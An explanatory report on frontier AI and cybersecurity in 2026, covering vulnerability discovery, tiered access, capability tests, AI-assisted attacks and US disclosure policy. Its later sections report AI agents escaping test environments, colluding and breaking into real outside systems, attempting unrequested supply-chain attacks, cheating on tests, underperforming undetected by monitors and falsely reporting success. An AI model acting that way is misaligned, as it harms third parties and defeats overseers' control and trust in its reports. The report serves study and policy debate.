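# Cybersecurity, national security and financial stability in the debate over access to frontier AI

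## What is a software vulnerability, and what does access to an AI model mean?

The debate over access to frontier AI is about who may use the most capable general-purpose AI models, on what terms, and who decides. Its present form dates from 7 April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public because it was skilled at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and named a group of companies, such as Microsoft, Apple and the bank JPMorganChase, that would get the model early to repair their own systems.

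Governments, banks, hospitals and power companies all run on software of this kind, so a company's decision about one product raised much older concerns about national security, financial stability and the protection of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger a country, such as power, water, health care, communications and payments. All three concerns depend on how a mistake in a program becomes an attack and on what it means to have or lose access to a model.

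### The life of one flaw

OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for security that some firewalls run on, contained a flaw for 27 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the details in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* after the flaw was repaired, so this example can be followed from beginning to end.

The vulnerability began with an improvement to the way computers exchange data over the internet. They send data in numbered pieces, and the receiver confirms what has arrived. Under the original rules, a receiver that had missed one piece could confirm only what came before it, and the sender then had to resend everything from that piece onward. An extension proposed in 1996 let the receiver confirm separate ranges of pieces, and OpenBSD's programmers added it in 1998. Their code keeps a list of the gaps, and when a confirmation comes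 in, it shortens or deletes the gaps that the confirmation covers and adds a new one at the end of the list if needed.

The programmers made two mistakes. First, the code checks that the end of a confirmed range is plausible but never checks the start, which is harmless on its own. The second mistake matters only when a single confirmation deletes the last gap on the list and also requires a new one. The code then tries to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. For this to happen, the start of the range would have to be at or below the start of the gap and also above the highest byte confirmed so far, which looks impossible for one number.

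The supposedly impossible condition can occur because of how the code compares sequence numbers. These numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero when they run out. OpenBSD subtracts one from the other and checks the sign of the result, which is correct as long as the two are within 2^31 (about two billion) of each other. Real traffic always stays within that limit, but an attacker can exceed it because the code doesn't check the start of the range. If the start is about 2^31 away from the true position, both comparisons overflow and the condition holds. Anyone who can connect to the machine can then crash it as often as they like.

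A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. Many programming mistakes never become vulnerabilities, but one in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, did. It had been in the code since 2003 and put nobody at risk until 2010, when programmers reorganised the surrounding code in a way that let a specially built video file trigger it.

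Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw in 2026, in one of about a thousand runs that together cost less than $20,000. As far as anyone has said publicly, the flaw was until then a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. The public record cannot show whether someone else had found it earlier, because people can find a flaw without telling anyone.

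Someone who finds a flaw can use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately, giving it time to write a repair, and publishing the details only afterwards or when a deadline passes. Anthropic allows at most 90 days plus a further 45. It also pays outside experts to check the most serious reports before sending them, which takes time but avoids overwhelming the volunteers who maintain much of this software. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, at the time of the April announcement, makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found so far. For some of the rest, the team published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the report that reveals none of its contents but lets anyone verify later that the report existed.

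A criminal group or an intelligence service can instead keep a flaw secret for its own use. The flaw stays useful until the software's maker learns of it, which may happen through rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw.

To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. For the OpenBSD flaw, the right sequence of packets is enough, but exploits are often much harder to build. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few stray bytes into memory, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn this into an attack. Modern systems also have layered defences. The Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, places its code and data at random positions in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know where anything is. Attackers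 can get round this by chaining flaws, using one to reveal the layout and another to overwrite memory. The number of vulnerabilities is therefore a poor measure of the number of possible attacks. The difficulty of building exploits also explains why Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to build them than about its ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at assembling complete chains of attack as a primary reason for the limited release.

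OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched the flaw, but a patch protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it. The time between the discovery of a flaw and the repair of the systems that have it is called the patch gap. Before the patch comes out, an attacker has to find the flaw unaided. Afterwards, the attacker can compare the old code with the new and see where the mistake was. As Carlini and colleagues put it, "the patch itself is a roadmap to the bug". They attribute a large share of real-world harm to N-days, which are flaws that are public and patched but still open on machines that have not been updated. The time an attacker needs to turn the patch into an exploit protects the owners of those machines. That protection is shrinking, because Mythos Preview wrote some exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

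### Dual use

The instruction that led to the OpenBSD discovery was essentially a request to find a security vulnerability in the program. A maintainer and an attacker would both ask for that. The model described the flaw, demonstrated it, and gave the steps to reproduce it. That answer is what a maintainer needs to write the patch and most of what an attacker needs to crash the machine. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this dual use as the reason the company's public models block most cyber work while approved professionals get more access.

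Under a compromise that let everyone search for flaws and forbade only writing exploits, defenders would misjudge which of their flaws are urgent. In FreeBSD, another free operating system, for example, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw that lets a stranger on the internet take complete control of a server that shares files over a network. Anthropic's researchers might have dismissed the flaw after reading the source code, because compilers normally place a guard value in memory that exposes this sort of overflow. But the compiler setting in FreeBSD adds the guard only to functions that hold arrays of characters, and this array held integers. The team noticed this only because the model had built a working exploit.

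Developers cannot easily leave hacking skills out of a model. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack; the ability came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and independent work, which also made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. If that is right, any company that improves a model's programming will also improve its hacking. Restrictions meant to prevent hacking would then also limit access to a product that people want for many other purposes.

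Computer security has dealt with dual-use tools before. Fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks, raised the same fear when they first came into wide use. Attackers did use them, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same path eventually, after a transition that may be rough. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a fuzzer only produces a crash, and turning that crash into an attack still took a person with rare skills, whereas Mythos Preview can do both.

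### Levels of access

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Everyone else sends requests to a computer that another party controls, and gets back whatever that party allows. Who can withdraw a model therefore depends mostly on who holds copies.

The narrowest level of access is internal use. Before April, Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview internally and had given access to an even smaller outside group than the one it later announced, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). At this stage the developer can switch the model off. But "internal" refers to who gives the model instructions, and the model may still be able to reach outside systems. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped an internal test environment and broke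 into part of a large online repository of AI code, according to CyberScoop reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

Next comes restricted release, in which the developer gives a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to users it has vetted. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Since October 2026 Anthropic has run three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes in some detail:

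- Defense Access covers the investigation of break-ins, the analysis of malicious software and the checking of vulnerabilities. Security teams can apply, and so can individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organisations qualify.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for a small group that may test power grids, flight systems or the networks through which banks pay each other. Anthropic reviews these applicants together with the US government.

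Anthropic tested a single model, Claude Opus 5.5, under three access tiers, with ten multistage hacking challenges and five attempts at each challenge per tier. With the public safeguards on, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, four attempts succeeded and the filters interrupted the other 46. Under Red Team Access, nothing interrupted the model and 34 attempts succeeded. The test was small and run by the company itself, but it suggests that what a model can do depends on the account making the request.

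The developer can withdraw a model from vetted users one by one, because the model still runs on the developer's computers or those of a partner cloud company. It can also withdraw access to a public service with safeguards, which is how most people use these models. The developer lets nearly everyone use such a service and screens their requests instead of vetting them. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, works with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said that this happens in under 5% of sessions and that harmless requests would sometimes be flagged. It also said that it probably cannot rule out every jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, and that it aims to make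 jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch in time.

A company can withdraw a public service, as became clear within days. On 12 June 2026, after a US government directive about access by foreign nationals, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and a related restricted model for all customers, according to the National Law Review. Withdrawal stops new requests but does not affect an exploit that a user has already saved.

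With open weights, the developer loses even that control. It publishes the model file, anyone can download and run it, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards. Neither the developer nor a government can withdraw the model, because nobody knows where all the copies are. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch's reporting, as relayed by The Vanguard USA. Even without a model's weights, a developer can copy some of its abilities by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic also uses Fable's classifiers to check for distillation, on the grounds that such a copy could appear without any safeguards.

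### Which model is which

Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was the first model in what Anthropic calls its Mythos class, and only vetted organisations ever had access to it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable is the public service with the classifiers on, while Mythos is the version for vetted users with some of them off. Anthropic has kept this pairing in later versions, most recently those announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026).

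OpenAI still compares newer models with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the previous generation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports one such comparison. GPT-6 Astra is the newer general-purpose model. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber from Astra and released it in November 2026 to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for vetted security testers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version trained for security work, and OpenAI says that it beats Astra on most such tasks even when Astra does not refuse them.

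Someone who fully bypassed Astra's safeguards would still have only Astra, which OpenAI says is the weaker tool for most security work. Fully bypassing Fable's cyber safeguards would effectively give them Mythos for hacking. Only the quality of a filter separates Fable, Anthropic's public product, from Mythos, its restricted one, and in June the US government objected to a possible way around that filter.

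## How well do frontier AI models find and exploit software flaws?

To take over a company's network, an intruder must find a flaw, write a working exploit for it, and then take dozens of further steps to get from the first machine to the valuable ones. A model may be good at finding flaws but fail to exploit them, or write excellent exploits but fail to navigate a large network, so evaluators test the three abilities separately.

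### Finding flaws

For Anthropic's search, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment without internet access, and had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads data straight from the internet or checks who is logging in gets a 5. A separate copy of the model then examined each file, starting with the highest rated. It read the code, guessed what might go wrong, and ran the program to test the guess. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention.

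Language models also invent flaws, and maintainers waste time checking them. Anthropic reduced this problem by looking mostly for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has reserved. A standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects such errors as they happen, so it can confirm whether a claimed flaw is real. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that the older model Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

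No tool can determine how serious a flaw is, so Anthropic had outside experts review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic used these results to estimate that it had reports of more than a thousand further critical flaws, which holds only if the unreviewed reports are as good as those 198. The clean record on false alarms applies to memory errors, which a tool can detect. Such tools don't detect logic errors, such as a permission check that a user can skip, so a person has to decide whether those are real.

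The Firefox bugs also bear on whether Mythos Preview found anything that older or smaller models would have missed, another doubt about the April announcement. Older models were clearly finding many bugs. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and grades the worst crash from each attempt on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused around 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, roughly twice as many as either older model, along with a handful at levels 3 and 4 and ten at level 5, all ten on fully patched software.

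Comparisons between frontier models and smaller ones depend heavily on what the tester shows them. A tester who gives a model the faulty function and asks whether anything is wrong with it has already done the search, and a model that always answers yes would also pass. Anthropic's costs give an idea of how much of the work lies in the search. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand, and Anthropic had to pay for them all because nobody could tell beforehand which would succeed. The other runs produced several dozen lesser findings. A small model that recognises the flaw when shown the right lines has at best matched the one successful $50 run.

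### Writing exploits

The largest difference between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, appeared in exploit writing. Anthropic tested both models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. Mozilla had fixed these flaws in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, a substantial step towards a working exploit.

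This result addresses the doubt about older models better than any count of flaws, because both models started from flaws that the older one had found. But an exploit for the browser's engine alone does not take over the computer, because browsers run web pages inside a sandbox, a compartment meant to contain the damage. Carlini and colleagues report that in one case Mythos Preview chained four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They also report that it found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart when they share a computer. The flaw lets one customer's system write into the host's memory, but the model could not build a working exploit from it.

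Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to run code on a remote system, left it to work overnight, and had a complete exploit the next morning. An outsider would have needed access to the model to do the same, but apparently not much skill.

All these figures come from the company that built the model, and OpenAI has since published comparable claims about its own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a top level called Critical. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Hardened systems are those whose owners have added extra defences. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not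 rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it was.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI did not fully trust the score, because a model may have seen known flaws and their exploits in its training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, that had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra took control of the engine far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with much less text. It also used two zero-days that OpenAI had not known about, which are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score because it could not have memorised flaws that nobody had published. In further tests led by human experts, Astra built one chain of exploits that took over a computer when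 a hardened browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user of a hardened operating system administrator rights.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra together with OpenAI, used 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's finds included a zero-day in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets.

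That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to many hardened systems. OpenAI's experts got through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but Irregular's hardest targets withstood attack. The two companies may distinguish hardened from fully hardened systems differently. The published evidence indicates that Astra can break into some well-defended systems, but not how many.

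Irregular's difficulty groups also warrant some caution. The company sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Predicted difficulty is apparently a weak guide to which challenges a model can solve, at least below the top group.

A developer that grades its own model has mixed motives. OpenAI had a reason to avoid the Critical rating for Astra, because it delayed parts of the release and required more safeguards. But buyers of security products can also take the rating as a sign that the model is very good. Outside tests help, although testers can only examine what a developer lets them use. The evidence for GPT-6 Cyber so far is mostly the company's own results, including the 81 Firefox flaws that Help Net Security reported.

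### Carrying an intrusion through

The most informative public tests of long intrusions come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would take 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

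A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, gives firmer evidence of progress. It includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching those computers, but the newer version finished the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

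In these simulations the model starts with a foothold inside the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, and says it cannot tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. Irregular's results give some indication, because they include tasks that test evasion, the skill of staying undetected. Astra scored 52% on these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The gap was much wider on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, where Astra succeeded 59% of the time, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and finished nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Models seem to be barely improving at evasion, even as their other skills improve quickly. This should reassure organisations that monitor their networks, but AISI's undefended simulation is fairly realistic for those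 that don't.

AISI also estimates how fast these abilities are growing. It measures how long a human expert needs for each task in a set of narrow hacking problems, then finds the task length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every 8 months, which means nearly tripling in a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growing almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above even the faster trend.

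AISI lists the weaknesses of this measure itself:

- Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer show where its limit is.
- AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest.
- AISI caps the amount of text a model may process at 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) so that it can compare old and new models. In the simulated networks it allows 100 million, and performance was still rising at that point. The cap therefore makes recent models look worse than they are.

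AISI's estimate of the doubling time before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from similar measurements for programming by METR, a research non-profit. The agreement makes a fast trend credible, but it does not show how soon a given model could break into a given bank.

Models can also distort test results by their own behaviour. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried to complete some task by exploiting the test or its surroundings, which can make a model appear to have a skill it lacks. Models can also hide their skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors detecting it.

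### How large was the jump?

Sceptics of the April announcement could point to AISI's own charts. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* noted that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the easier, isolated tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The gap was larger on expert tasks, where Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's averages as 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4 (AISI's April post had 73% for Mythos Preview). But within weeks a competitor's model, GPT-5.5, was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, at 71.4%.

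Modest gains on single tasks can produce a large jump in success on long attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that manages each step 95% of the time finishes the whole attack with a probability of 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 98% per step, the probability is 0.98^32, or about 52%. A gain of three percentage points per step therefore nearly triples the success rate for the whole attack, which is the rate that matters to anyone worried about attacks. Real intrusions are messier, since a model can retry a failed step or find a way round it, but the arithmetic explains how careful people could look at the same model in April 2026 and disagree about whether much had changed, depending on whether they measured single steps or whole attacks.

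Frontier models also have only a short lead over models that anybody can download. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models, found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 was still behind the leading closed American models. If the gap stays the same, by the end of the year freely available models may be able to do what Mythos Preview could do in April.

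### Attacks and incidents outside tests

Victims of an attack usually see what it did to their systems but have to guess which tools the attacker used. Better evidence comes from the attacker's files or the records of the company that provided the model.

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few key decisions. The model also produced false reports of success, including login details that did not work. Anthropic was well placed to judge how much of the work the model did, because the requests ran through its service. But outsiders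 cannot inspect its records, and the case for Chinese state backing rests on Anthropic's word.

#### Agents that left their tests

In 2026, the best-documented AI break-ins occurred during tests of developers' own agents, which attacked outside systems without any criminal directing them. Agents are AI systems that work through a task over many steps without supervision.

The largest case was the escape from OpenAI's test environment, which began in July with ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI code, and gained access to its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. METR investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated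 from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them.

ITPro reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude also broke into third parties' systems. Australia's government said in September that an OpenAI agent had got into one of its health statistics portals in June, according to *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

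In July AISI lost control of a test that compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents live internet access to match the conditions a human attacker has, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. AISI reported that in 10 of the runs the agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models, and that the instructions had named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. In October AISI published an analysis of why, during the incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people will install.

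Nobody disputes that AI carried out these attacks, because the testers have the logs. The attacks are weaker evidence of what criminals can do, since the agents ran with safeguards off and, in OpenAI's case, in very large numbers. They do show that current models can get into real systems whose owners did not know about the test, which simulations without defenders do not establish.

How often a model goes beyond its task is separate from how capable it is, and tests disagree on whether Astra does so more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a simulation with the hardest ExploitGym tasks and some tempting security systems nearby. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. In September, AISI ran a different simulation, also with Astra's cyber classifiers off, in which the possible victims were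 simulated maintainers of open-source software. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from Socket, a company that sells software security, sensibly concludes that good behaviour in some settings does not establish that Astra will respect its limits everywhere.

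#### The South Korean banks

A series of attacks hit South Korean banks from late September 2026. Reuters counted at least nine banks that had disclosed an attack or that local media had named as targets. President Lee Jae Myung said on 6 October that there were signs of AI in some of the attacks, according to *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* in The Straits Times. A day later, the US security company CrowdStrike published much more specific evidence. It had found servers that the attacker used, which held files from the attacker's sessions with AI tools.

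According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that connects a language model to ordinary security-testing tools. By CrowdStrike's account, that model was mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, and asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. Some headlines focused on Claude. Vetting the users of Mythos would not have stopped this attacker, who relied mainly on a model available to anyone.

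The damage was limited. Shinhan Bank reported that about 25,000 customers were affected, with names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits exposed. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) gives 119 affected customers for KB Kookmin Bank and 89 for Hana Bank. The systems CrowdStrike says the attacker got into were peripheral to the banks' operations, such as a service brokers use to ask about loans.

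There is therefore good evidence that the attacker used AI, but little reliable evidence of who the attacker was. CrowdStrike has "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese, based on the choice of ARTEX and on prompts in Chinese, and it thinks the motive was money. In one session the attacker asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province, but had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. A man who answered the phone at the number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about it. South Korean police had identified 28 internet addresses and found that the attacker used most of them to hide their tracks.

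#### The British warning

On 27 November 2026 an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, but payments continued. Three days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI tools. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) quotes the reason he gave at the hearing, which was the "speed and nature of the activity" that officials had observed. This is much weaker evidence than CrowdStrike's, because conventional attack software is also fast, and an observer who sees only the victim's side can easily confuse it with AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has not named the tools or the attackers, and has not completed its forensic investigation.

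Burnham's claim fits a broader pattern already reported by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations defend themselves. The NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September 2026. Some of the attacks took services offline or gave the attackers a foothold. The attackers used programs of the same general kind as ARTEX, which let a model operate ordinary hacking tools, look at the results and adjust its next attempt. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, citing the NCSC's statement, reports that the attackers ran these programs on cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers.

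The NCSC's account differs from the April announcement. In the attacks the NCSC describes, the attackers used old flaws faster, more persistently and at lower cost. They found no new flaws, and their tools gave them no abilities that an ordinary attacker lacks. A rise in reports may be partly due to victims now looking for signs of AI, and the zero-days that worry Anthropic and OpenAI could be in use undetected. But in the attacks that the NCSC has seen, installing the available patches would have left the attackers far fewer flaws to exploit.

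## Why do states treat software flaws as a matter of national security?

Governments run much the same commercial software as everyone else. A state that learns of a flaw in Windows therefore knows that its own ministries and arms suppliers are vulnerable, and that it could use the flaw to break into an adversary's systems. It cannot fix the flaw only for itself, because the patch goes to every customer.

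States have reasons both to keep software flaws secret and to get them fixed. Secret flaws let intelligence services copy files they could not get any other way, and let police open a suspect's phone. States can also use them for sabotage. The Stuxnet worm, which journalists traced to the United States and Israel, used four Windows zero-days to reach the machines that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges. But while a state keeps a flaw secret, its own hospitals and power companies run the flawed software too, and anyone else who finds the flaw can use it against them.

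### How the US government decides

The US government uses the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. In US government usage, "equities" are the interests that agencies have in a matter. The White House published the current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017.

An agency must submit any flaw it finds or buys that is new and not publicly known. The submission goes to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive networks. The secretariat has one working day to notify the other members, who have five working days to say whether the flaw concerns them and whether they agree with the submitting agency's proposal. If they can't settle a disagreement, the case goes to the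 Equities Review Board, which votes if it can't reach consensus.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. Four of them benefit most from keeping a flaw secret: the CIA, the Director of National Intelligence, the Justice Department (with the FBI) and the Defense Department (with the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force). The other six generally have more to lose from an attack on the country's own systems: the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, the Treasury, Energy and State, and the White House budget office.

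Under the charter, the default is to disclose a flaw unless the government has an overriding interest in using it. To assess the defensive risk, the board asks how widely people use the product, how hard the flaw is to exploit, how likely others are to find it, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs this risk against how useful the flaw is to spies, soldiers or police, and whether they could get the same result by other means. It also considers how relations with industry and other countries would change if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

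Some flaws never reach the board. The charter exempts flaws that the government cannot share because of an agreement with a partner or a sensitive operation. An agency that buys a hacking tool also may not learn which flaw the tool uses. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, and then said it could not submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical details. The charter also leaves out systems that are open to attack only because someone configured them badly.

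Outsiders can check very little of this. According to the first official figures, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025, the government disclosed 39 software flaws in 2023, including ten it had withheld in earlier years. The figures do not include the number it still withholds.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is the best-known case of a government keeping a software flaw secret and then losing control of it. The NSA used this exploit against the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker run code on another machine without a password or any mistake by the user. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some of them had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft.

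A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools and began publishing them in 2016. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, after the NSA warned the company, according to the Washington Post. The group published EternalBlue a month later. In May, WannaCry, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed in June, and the two governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. It started in a Ukrainian accounting program, spread with the help of EternalBlue and stolen passwords, and destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

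If the flaw had been patched in 2012, most of the vulnerable machines would have been updated or replaced by 2017, and the tool would have been far less useful to North Korea and Russia. An earlier disclosure would still have left some machines without the patch. Supporters of the NSA's decision can also point out that a patch had been available for two months when WannaCry struck, so the victims' slowness caused much of the harm.

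The Shadow Brokers published a finished exploit, so nobody needed to rediscover the flaw. A state can also reveal a flaw by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese-linked group it calls Buckeye had used variants of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published the originals. Symantec thought Buckeye might have observed an NSA attack and copied the tools from it.

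### How often do others find the same flaw?

A state can guard its tools better and use them more sparingly, but it can't stop other people from searching the same software. The argument for keeping a flaw secret therefore depends on whether others will find it too. If nobody else ever would, secrecy would expose the state's own citizens only to leaks, but if a rival has already found the flaw, secrecy leaves it open for the rival to use.

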